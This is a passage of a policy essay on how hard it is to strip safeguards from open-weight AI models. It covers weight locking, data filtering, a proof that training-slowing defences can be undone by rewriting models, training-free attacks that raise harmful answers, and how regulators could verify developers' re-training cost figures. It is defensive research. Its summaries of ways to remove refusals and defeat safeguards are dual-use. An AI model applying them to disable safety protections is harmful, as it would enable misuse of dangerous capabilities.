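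Only DETER became harder to undo as the models grew. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, had pointed to the lack of rigorous studies of how resistance scales and called the question a strategic crux. The DETER result is a first answer for one method. But the largest model tested is hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight models, and Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting on it than on the others, so it is uncertain whether the trend would hold at full scale.

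Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, lock a model's weights by replacing some of its main components with very deep stacks of thin layers that compute nearly the same thing. Training the model requires storing or recalculating each layer's intermediate results, which someone who only runs it can discard straight away. Training therefore takes much more memory or computation, while ordinary use becomes only somewhat slower.

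The increase in fine-tuning compute, of at least 6.4 times, came from tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The locked model lost some ability, with its score falling from 40.3% to 36.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 55.9% to 50.7% on one set of science questions.

If removing a model's refusals cost 20 cents, locking the model would raise the cost to only $1.28. Locking also makes it more expensive to adapt the model for harmless purposes, because it affects fine-tuning on any subject.

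An attacker can also convert the locked components back into ordinary ones. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this costs about as much as the locking, and they acknowledge that one person could do it and share the result. The cost is low for the model they tested. The second phase of locking processed about 820 million tokens, which at eight operations per parameter per token comes to roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $3 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The first phase and inefficient use of the chips would add to this. A large model would cost far more to convert, but the conversion would still need to be done only once.

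### Why one safeguard gives very different figures

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten existing safeguards, most of them at five step sizes. They stopped each run when the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions, or after 510 steps. The earlier examples of how step size affects a test came from this comparison. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the safeguards, at the step sizes that were slowest and fastest for the attacker.

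| Safeguard | Steps at the slowest setting | Steps at the fastest setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| ELM, an unlearning method | 120 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | More than 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | More than 510 | 30 |
| TAR | More than 510 | 66 |
| Strict data filtering (two settings only) | More than 510 | 126 |

Every safeguard in the table took at least four times as many steps to break at one setting as at another, and for RMU the difference was more than twentyfold. The ranking also changed with the setting. At the slowest setting, RMU and TAR were indistinguishable because neither failed within the budget. At the fastest, TAR took almost three times as many steps to break as RMU, but that was still only 66 steps.

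The filtered model is the one from O'Brien and colleagues, who had reported resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues it passed 60% after 126. The results conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that models could guess. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used the ordinary test, on which the filtered model already scored 40.8% before any fine-tuning. It therefore needed a smaller gain to reach 60%, and some of that gain may have come from learning how to answer this kind of question. If a legal limit were set at 60% on the ordinary test, the same model would exceed it with much less fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues' result suggests.

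The proof by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues that an attacker can undo SpecDef applies to a broad class of safeguards. Fine-tuning has to take small steps wherever a small change in the weights causes a large change in the model's error. A developer can exploit this by rewriting the model so that some weights have an enormous effect, without changing its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning then becomes very slow or breaks down. SpecDef works this way, and when the researchers made the effect strong enough, it stopped ordinary fine-tuning at every step size they tried.

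Let M be the factor by which the developer magnifies these weights. The proof shows that an attacker who is willing to make the model about k times larger can reduce the factor to its kth root:

remaining factor = M^(1/k)

If M is 1 million, a model three times as large reduces the factor to 100. Suppose training works normally at 100. The developer could square M to 1 trillion, but the attacker would then need a model only six times the original size. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to the size of the model, while the developer has to increase M exponentially to keep up.

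They tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, whose refusals they could normally remove within 10 training steps. Undoing the protection required a model about four times as large with a factor of 100,000, and about ten times as large with a factor of 10 million. At the higher factor, each training step also took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases might discourage a hobbyist with one small graphics card, but would hardly hinder a well-funded group.

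The proof applies to safeguards that work by slowing training. It does not determine how much text a model needs to learn facts it has never seen, so it leaves open how strong filtering can be.

### Rewriting the model and the case for filtering

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues asked whether the measured advantage of filtering comes from missing knowledge. They used the fact that different sets of weights can give a model exactly the same answers. Two such versions of the model can still respond differently to the same training. Similarly, 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both equal 24, but adding 1 to the first number raises the result by 4 in one case and by 2 in the other.

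They took the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues and trained both on some of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs for each version. In their original forms, the unfiltered model learned faster, reaching 68.9% on the questions used for training, while the filtered model reached 58.5%. The researchers then rewrote the filtered model in an equivalent form that was easier to train, and it reached 69.3%, which closed the gap. As described in the discussion of legal duties, rewriting the unfiltered model in a form that was harder to train made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

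A difference in training steps therefore can't by itself show that one model lacks knowledge another has. A fair test should let the attacker rewrite the model first and should count the compute this takes.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues go further in their introduction and call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured an artifact of the form in which the developers wrote the model. Their experiment doesn't fully support this. On questions not seen in training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Scores varied enough between runs that this gap could be chance, but it could also reflect knowledge that the filtered model still lacked. The main comparison also uses a faster form of the filtered model but the original form of the unfiltered one. An attacker who can rewrite one model should be able to rewrite the other, and the gap might then reappear.

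The two teams also set the attacker different tasks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a large body of scientific text and used tests that are hard to pass by guessing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained on the test's own questions for a much shorter time. Nobody has yet shown that a rewritten filtered model would fail the longer test. Until someone runs that test, the 10,000-step result applies only to the weights in their original form.

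In their discussion, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, which the evidence does support. They say that filtering can still be useful, but that removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery. This is partly because a model can learn most of what it needs for a harmful task from harmless data. They construct a simple example in which a model's output contains no information about the correct answers, yet a single training step makes it answer perfectly, because the input already contains a feature that determines the answers. A model trained on general chemistry and biology might similarly have most of the necessary background and lack only a few facts.

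This is a reason for regulators to require a measurement of the attacker's cost, even from a developer with an excellent filter. A report on how many documents the developer removed is evidence of effort, but it can't establish how much an attacker would have to spend.

### Tampering without training

Some attacks on open-weight models require no fine-tuning. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls all of its input and can change its internal signals while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports tests of such attacks on three models, including one whose developers had built safety into pre-training and one with a safeguard meant to make the model lose its abilities if someone fine-tuned it for harm. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers, even though they required fewer resources than fine-tuning.

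*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports similar results for defences designed to survive harmful fine-tuning. Very little compute was enough to raise the attack success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

If an attacker can get round a model's refusals without training it, a law that counts only training compute can overstate how hard the model is to misuse. Re-training may take a lot of compute while misuse takes almost none. Weight locking, for example, makes training take more compute but deliberately leaves the model easy to run, so there is no reason to expect it to stop an attack that only requires running the model.

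Filtering should hold up better, because changing a model's internal signals can stop its refusals but can't give it facts it never learned. The evidence mostly fits this. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of their filtered models, scores rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions but not on the test where the model couldn't compare the options. They suspected that the attack had improved the model's guessing rather than uncovered hidden knowledge. Their experiment with abstracts showed that supplying the missing facts in the prompt can still get around filtering.

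A law could deal with this by setting two conditions. The developer would first have to show that nobody can reach the capability target using the training-free methods in the attack family. The compute needed for re-training would be worth measuring only after that. If a model failed the first condition, an attacker would need almost no compute to reach the target, however well the model resisted fine-tuning.

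### What a test report must state

Most developers of open-weight models publish nothing a regulator could use for this purpose. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open the safe, but a buyer knows what the rating means. A claim that a safeguard "resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning" leaves out the tools, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

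A sound report on an AI safeguard would need to include at least the following:

- **The model.** The report should identify the exact weights tested, the number of parameters and the format of the weights. If the developer will release both a base model and an assistant, it should test both.
- **The attacks.** The report should list the methods that the testers used and the important ones they left out. It should state whether they tried attacks without training, rewrote the model in equivalent forms, or supplied missing information in the prompt.
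- **The attacker's data.** Testers should describe what the attacker had to learn from and how difficult it would be to obtain. They should also confirm that the final test used different questions.
- **The search.** For each method, the report should give the number of training choices tried, the range they covered and the total compute. A result from one setting is close to worthless, as the table of step sizes shows.
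- **The repeats.** The report should give the number of runs, how many succeeded and how much the results varied. An average is not enough, because it can hide the attacks that worked.
- **The measure of success.** Testers should state the target score, the score from guessing, and the scores of the safeguarded and unprotected models before any attack. They should use more than one question format.
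- **General ability.** The report should show what the safeguard did to the model's other abilities and how much of them each attack destroyed.
- **The cost.** Testers should give tokens, FLOP and GPU-hours for each run, with any preparation listed separately.

Testers should also record scores throughout each attack. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, does this because testing only before and after an attack can miss what happens in between. For example, a model might reach the target after 200 steps and then get worse as training continues. A tester who looked only at the end would record a failed attack, although the attacker could have stopped at step 200.

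A published report doesn't need to give the exact settings of a successful attack. It can give the range that the testers searched and the cost of the best result, while the regulator receives the details needed to repeat it. The main finding could then take a standard form:

> The successful attack that used the least compute brought the model to ______ on ______. Each run used ______ FLOP, and ______ of ______ runs succeeded. The testers tried ______ methods and ______ combinations of settings, using ______ FLOP in total. They did not test ______.

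If no attack succeeded, the first two sentences should instead give the most compute the testers used in a single run and the highest score they reached. A regulator could then see whether the safeguard had survived a serious attempt or the testers had stopped early.

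## Checking a cost that only the developer can see

To check a developer's figure for re-training cost, a regulator needs the model's weights, suitable attack data and enough chips to run the attacks. Before release, the developer has all of these and the regulator usually has none. The developer also benefits from a high figure, which lets it release the model.

### Who can observe what

| | Open-weight model before release | Open-weight model after release | Closed model before release | Closed model after release |
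|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer. If it rents chips, the cloud company knows the chip-hours | Anyone can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens stays private unless the developer publishes it | Developer, and a cloud company if it rents chips | No change |
| Training data | Developer | Developer, unless it publishes the data. Outsiders can test what the model knows | Developer | Developer. Outsiders can only question the model through the company's service |
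| Safeguard method | Developer | Anyone can study the protected weights, but may have to guess how the developer made them | Developer | Developer. Users can't easily tell a trained refusal from the work of a filter |
| Test logs | Developer and any testers it admits | No change, unless the developer publishes them | Developer and any testers it admits | No change, unless the developer publishes them |
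| Re-training cost | Developer and any testers who have the weights | Anyone with enough chips and data can look for a cheaper attack | Developer and any testers it allows to train the model | No change, except that customers of a fine-tuning service can attack the model through the service |

An open-weight model's safeguard gets its most thorough check after release, when anyone with enough chips can attack it and publish a lower estimate of the compute needed to remove it. By then the developer can't recall the weights. Before release, a regulator could still block the model, but it has to rely on tests by the developer or by outsiders the developer has given access.

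While a model's weights stay private, the regulator has to rely on the developer to measure how hard the safeguards are to remove. Customers of a fine-tuning service can take their own measurements, but these include the work of getting past the company's screening of uploaded data. A thief who has the weights doesn't face that screening, so the customers' figure may be much too high for a stolen copy.

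OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 are one of the few public examples of a developer attacking its own open-weight model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in hacking, and kept those versions private. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the model didn't reach the company's "High" level of capability in either area, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training software. Testing by developers has an advantage here because few attackers have tools that good.

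The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed the method from outside. METR (2025) explains that OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would help bring out dangerous abilities or add a relevant test, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations. The time limit is understandable before a product launch, but an attacker has no such deadline. A reviewer of methods can also point out a missing attack but can't tell what it would have achieved unless someone runs it.

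### Why a weaker search gives a better figure

A developer can try only some of the attacks in the attack family, so the lowest cost it finds is an upper limit on the re-training cost. A developer that wants to report a high figure can therefore do so without lying, by ending its search for attacks early.

In this invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, jointly train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law requires re-training to take at least 10²¹ FLOP, and each company files its own report. Alder tries ordinary fine-tuning at three step sizes. Birch tries four methods with 40 combinations of settings each. Both stop every run at 2.5 billion tokens. The dollar figures use Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

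| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 160 |
| Tokens in the cheapest successful attack | 2.5 billion | 100 million |
| Compute for that attack | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP ($2,100) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP ($84) |
| Most compute the whole search could use | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP ($6,300) | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP ($336,000) |
| Result under the law | Pass | Fail |

Both companies reported their findings honestly. The compute needed to re-train the model is at most 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP whichever company files the report, and an attack that neither tried might need less. Birch spent up to 53 times as much as Alder on testing, and the result blocks the release.

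If 2% of the possible settings would undo the safeguard with less compute than the legal floor, a tester who picks settings at random has a 94% chance of missing all of them after three runs and a 4% chance after 160. If only 0.2% of settings work, the tester needs about 1,500 runs to bring the chance below 5%. Skilled testers do better than random picking, but more runs won't reveal a method they haven't thought of.

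A regulator can't easily narrow the search to the attacks that matter. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which attack settings are necessary for a proper test and which are redundant, and that trying them all would take too much compute.

A record of how the lowest cost changed during the search would help. If Birch's figure was still falling in its last 20 runs, more runs would probably lower it further. Birch had a better reason to stop if the figure hadn't changed in the last 100 runs. Developers could supply this record with almost no extra work, since they have to log the runs anyway.

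### Errors in the figure for training compute

If the law sets the floor as a share of training compute, the regulator also has to check how much compute the developer used for training. The European Commission's guidelines allow an architecture-based estimate, which for dense models can use the six-operations rule, or a hardware-based one. The hardest part of a hardware-based estimate is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached. An error of a fifth in utilisation produces an error of a fifth in the estimate. For example, 1,000 A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, perform 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation and 3.9 × 10²³ at 48%.

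The architecture-based method also has errors. The six-operations shortcut leaves out some of the work of handling long passages, and it overstates compute when applied to all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. It also ignores operations that the chips repeat to save memory, which is the main reason O'Brien and colleagues reported 38% more compute for their filtered models than the shortcut gives. Two estimates made in good faith can therefore differ by more than the Commission's 30% tolerance. A regulator should ask for both estimates, and for an explanation when they differ.

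Some of the compute in the denominator, such as that used for synthetic data the developer discarded, leaves no trace in the finished model. An outsider who knew the model's parameter count and number of training tokens would still leave it out of an estimate.

Understating training compute makes a safeguard look stronger under this kind of floor. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the known attack that needs the least compute takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The attack takes 0.08% of training compute, so the model fails a floor of 0.1%. If the developer's estimate of training compute is 30% too low, the share rises to 0.11% and the model passes. An error of this size matters only in close cases, though. Alder's search produced a figure 25 times higher than Birch's, so a regulator with limited staff should spend most of their time on how the developer searched for attacks.

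Developers often keep training compute secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't share publicly. Secrecy is also a problem for people who modify models, because they may need the compute figure to work out their own legal position. The European Commission gives them fallback values for when they don't know it.

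An early draft of California's SB 1047 was more direct. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the amendments, quotes a clause under which a fine-tuned model stopped being a "derivative" of the original once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. Responsibility then passed to the modifier. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

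The draft also required developers who gave access in a form that allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. As Mowshowitz puts it, developers had to disclose their training compute "so we can divide by four". A developer could have published only the figure for 25% of its training compute, but anyone could have multiplied that by four to get the total. The developer of an open-weight model would in effect have had to disclose its training compute to everyone.

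The version the legislature passed replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modifier needed to know only that the original was a covered model. A fixed minimum for re-training compute would have the same advantage over a minimum set as a share of the original training compute. If drafters prefer a share, they could let developers disclose training compute to the regulator in confidence. Disclosure, whether confidential or public, would not show that the figure is correct.

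### A fixed public test

A regulator could make Alder and Birch run the same search by publishing the attacks, the settings and the number of runs. Their results would then be comparable, and neither company could gain by stopping early. *TamperBench* is a possible starting point for this shared search.

Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests encourages superficial safeguards, but a single fixed test could do the same, as could any prescribed pass mark. They note that no existing framework comes close to covering all the ways to tamper with a model. Researchers have hardly tried pruning (deleting parts of a model), merging or distillation against safeguards designed to resist tampering. A regulator could keep some of the test's attacks secret and change them regularly. The result would still be an upper limit on the re-training cost, but the regulator would know how large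 a search had produced it.

### Testers with access before release

If independent testers had the weights, they could run their own attacks while the regulator could still stop a release. In autumn 2026, two leading companies gave outsiders unusually deep access, though for other purposes.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a team of six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

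One of those categories is model architecture, which would matter for a tampering test. If METR published the FLOP and the number of tokens used in an attack, readers could estimate the model's parameter count by dividing the FLOP by six times the number of tokens. Anthropic might reasonably want to remove one of the figures, but outsiders could not then check the calculation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, illustrates how much redaction can remove. It examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and to list important evidence that it could and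 couldn't discuss.

When a test measures the compute needed for re-training, the public may need to know little more than whether the testers found an attack below the legal floor. The regulator needs the full report, because it may have to repeat the attack or defend its decision in court. A law could let the company keep its right to redact the public report but require the testers to give the regulator the unredacted version.

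METR's task at Anthropic is to assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. This could include tampering tests but doesn't single them out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company. The scope of the access at OpenAI is clearer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

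Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own control mechanisms, and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring of its models. Transluce will review internal tests for behaviour such as deception. None of these assignments tests how much fine-tuning it would take to undo a safeguard. They examine how models behave under OpenAI's control, not how someone else could alter them.

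The terms of these pilots would also need to change before the pilots could serve as a model for tampering tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and can use some of their own tools. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. An open-weight model awaiting release is still internal, so under a similar rule the testers couldn't warn the public about a weak safeguard until after the weights were released.

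Permission to use a model also differs from permission to train it. METR's access at OpenAI includes sampling from versions of the model saved during training, which means running them and reading their output. A tampering test requires changing the weights many times, and somebody has to pay for the compute. OpenAI does so for the Transluce pilot. If a developer paid for a tampering test and also set its budget, it would control the size of the search and so influence the result. The law should set the minimum budget, even if the developer pays.

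NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company can narrow them when it likes. A legal right of access would prevent that, but it would also give more people access to valuable weights, which one of them might leak.

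Even with full access, outsiders can only find an upper limit on the compute needed for re-training, just as the developer does. But unlike the developer, they gain nothing from stopping their tests early.

### Rewards, later measurements and penalties

A regulator could pay anyone who demonstrates an attack that costs less than the developer's figure. This would bring in people with methods that the official testers hadn't considered. But the reward has to be large enough to justify the search. If a search as big as Birch's costs $336,000 in compute and has a one-in-four chance of success, a researcher would need a reward of more than $1.3 million to break even on average. Smaller rewards would mostly attract people with clever ideas that are cheap to try.

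Rewards work best after an open release, when everyone has the weights, but a successful claim then comes too late to stop the release. Offering them earlier would mean giving the weights to many strangers. Claimants would also have to report in confidence, because a published method could save attackers months of work. If nobody claims the reward, the regulator learns little unless it knows how many people tried.

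Measuring again after release has the same drawback for that model, but it can correct the developer's figure. A regulator that funded such tests would learn which developers' figures are reliable and could inspect the others more closely next time. Developers would also have a reason to search properly if they expected someone to repeat the work. For closed models, later tests depend on the same access as earlier ones.

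Penalties can directly influence how much effort a developer puts into the search. They should depend on whether the search was careless, judged by what testers knew at the time. If the law punished every developer whose figure later turned out too high, it would punish some for attacks nobody could have foreseen. Alder would go unpunished if the law covered only false statements. A workable rule might require a minimum number of methods and runs, a log of every run including the failures, and a penalty for leaving out an attack that was well known at the time. The regulator would still find it hard to prove carelessness without expert staff.

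The early draft of SB 1047 counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities" (the quotation is from Mowshowitz). A developer couldn't have dismissed an outside demonstration by arguing that ordinary users would never make those changes. The draft also based damages on average compute prices instead of what the developer said its model had cost. A law that states re-training cost in dollars could likewise use market prices, so that a developer couldn't raise the figure by assuming expensive chips.

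### Hardware records

Records from chips and data centres can help confirm training compute. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now because the companies already log chip type, hours, power and network traffic. Software can also recognise AI training from such signals. It was 95% accurate across ten model designs in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The main gap is that one cloud company's records don't include chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

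Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can tamper with them. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheat. A more secure proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so a law passed now couldn't rely on such chips before the early 2030s.

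Billing records could also confirm part of a developer's test report. If Birch claims 160 long runs, the chip-hours for those runs should appear in the records. Pretending to search would save little, because the developer would have to use the same amount of compute on something else. The records can't show whether the attacks were any good.

They also would not reveal real attackers. Birch's lowest-compute attack takes about nine days on one chip running at 150 trillion operations a second, or roughly an afternoon on several dozen. No cloud company would notice a job that small among its ordinary customers' jobs.

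Casper and colleagues describe research on "proof of training", cryptographic methods that may eventually let a developer show that it trained a model by a stated process while keeping the details private. This might let a regulator confirm that the developer filtered its data, but it wouldn't show how hard the filtered model is to re-train.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose reporting results both with and without safeguards, which would give a regulator another check. Their "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, so it approximates what an attacker has after removing the safeguards completely. Either result alone can mislead, since refusals can hide dangerous knowledge and a model that refuses nothing may be harmless because it lacks such knowledge.

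They apply this to decisions about release. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards but refuses reliably with them, they think a company might offer it through a restricted service but shouldn't publish the weights. This assumes that attackers can remove the safeguards, which is fair for trained refusals. The assumption would be too strict for a safeguard that was hard to remove, and the two results can't show whether a safeguard is hard to remove.

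Developers should therefore add a third result, the score after an attack with a stated budget. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU appeared to have removed most of the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, judging by the scores before and after it was applied, but fine-tuning restored most of that knowledge.

The comparison is hardest to make for data filtering. A developer who trains a model to refuse can usually make a version that doesn't, and Bowen and colleagues say developers without one should create a "helpful-only" version for testing. But a model trained on filtered data has no unfiltered version unless the developer trains a second model from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small models. For the model in the invented example, that would cost another $8.4 million at 2024 prices. A regulator could instead accept a comparison between two smaller models,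 though the difference might not be the same at full size.

These tests also produce dangerous models. A thief would want a version without safeguards or one that testers have successfully attacked, and Bowen and colleagues list stored pre-mitigation weights among the security risks. A more thorough search creates more of these copies. A law that requires the search should also require developers and testers to secure the copies, record enough for the regulator to repeat the result, and then delete the copies they no longer need.

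## Choosing the required figure and keeping it current

Drafters can derive the required cost of an attack from the budget of the attacker they want to stop, the number of years they want the safeguard to last, and an estimate of how fast attacks get cheaper. The estimate is the weakest part of the calculation, and plausible values for it give required costs that differ by a factor of 27.

### From an attacker's budget to a required cost

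Nobody can strengthen a safeguard in weights that people have already downloaded. On the day of release, undoing the safeguard must therefore cost enough that it will still be beyond the attacker's budget at the end of the period. If B is the budget, T the number of years and r the factor by which an attack gets cheaper each year, then:

required cost at release = B × r^T

Suppose the law is meant to ensure that a safeguard holds for three years against someone with $10,000. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. If nothing else changes, r is 1.4 and the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to undo when the model is released. Epoch AI has also estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, the two trends make r 4.2 and raise the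 required cost to about $740,000. The strongest attack that data filtering has withstood in published tests cost about $200 by the highest available estimate.

The right budget depends on a judgment about who is dangerous, and $10,000 may be too low. Anyone who can afford the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon may not be deterred by another $10,000. But raising the budget to $1 million multiplies both answers by 100. The higher one becomes $74 million, slightly more than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. No safeguard could meet that requirement on a model that cost less to train, because the attacker would train a new one instead.

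How long a safeguard needs to last depends on what the delay is for. If other defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, will take three years to put in place, a safeguard that lasts one year leaves a two-year gap. A longer period requires a much higher figure when prices fall quickly. If they fall 4.2-fold a year, extending the period from three years to five raises the required figure from $740,000 to $13 million.

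### How fast attacks get cheaper

The hardware estimate agrees with newer evidence. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, "six times faster than compute". If this compares exponential rates, compute gets about 1.5-fold cheaper a year, which would raise the lower requirement from $27,000 to $34,000.

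Roodman and Bye's figure of 13 should not itself be used as r, because it measures the cost of running a model, while an attacker who fine-tunes pays for training. Using it would give a requirement of $22 million. The figure may also include changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

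Algorithms may be improving faster than they used to, judging by more recent data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

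That factor of seven doesn't translate into a value for r. A model predicts text better if its developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, but only greater efficiency makes an attack cheaper. The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and unused compute at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Still, the data are a reason not to assume that the older threefold estimate is an upper limit.

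The most relevant evidence on algorithms comes from a much smaller scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the compute of the $200 attack. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. With the hardware trend included, r is about 2.6.

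This could still be too high for an attacker, who starts from somebody else's finished model and can't easily change its architecture. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many innovations help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. Rates measured on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how fast the compute needed for a small fine-tuning run falls.

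| Assumed fall in cost per year | Basis | Required for 1 year | Required for 3 years | Required for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Hardware only | $14,000 | $27,400 | $54,000 |
| 2.6-fold | Hardware, and small-scale efficiency gains from Patel and Han | $26,000 | $176,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4.2-fold | Hardware, and Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms | $42,000 | $741,000 | $13 million |

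All the figures in the table are for a budget of $10,000. The first row is the safest to defend, because hardware gets cheaper for every attacker whether or not anyone invents a better attack. The other rows depend on the assumption that attacks improve about as steadily as training does, but a new attack can suddenly make a safeguard much cheaper to undo. In experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, for example, rewriting a small model in an equivalent form made one recovery about 11 times faster, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress at 4.2-fold a year.

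### Whether bigger models are harder to attack

The $200 estimate is for a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the models that worry regulators are far larger. A simple scaling law describes how the cost might grow:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

C₀ is the known compute for attacking a model with N₀ parameters, C is the compute for attacking one with N parameters, and k determines how fast compute rises with model size. An attack's compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, according to the six-operations rule. If the attack takes the same number of steps and tokens on every model, attacking a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute, so k is 1.

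On that assumption, the $200 attack would cost $2,000 at 70 billion parameters and $20,000 at 700 billion, still short of the $27,000 requirement. The table shows the value of k needed to meet each requirement.

| Cost to reach | k needed at 70 billion parameters | k needed at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $27,400 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| $176,000 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| $741,000 | 3.57 | 1.78 |

These values depend on the starting cost. If the starting cost is $9, the estimate at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the required k rises by about 1.3 at 70 billion parameters and about 0.7 at 700 billion.

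The value of k may well be below 1, because bigger models tend to learn from fewer examples and may be able to work out missing facts from related subjects that the filter left in.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of k for a dangerous ability in a large model. The nearest evidence comes from Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments. From their 113-million-parameter model to their 1.03-billion-parameter model, the compute needed to undo filtering alone rose sevenfold, which implies a k of about 0.9. The compute needed to undo filtering combined with suppression rose 49-fold, which implies a k of about 1.8.

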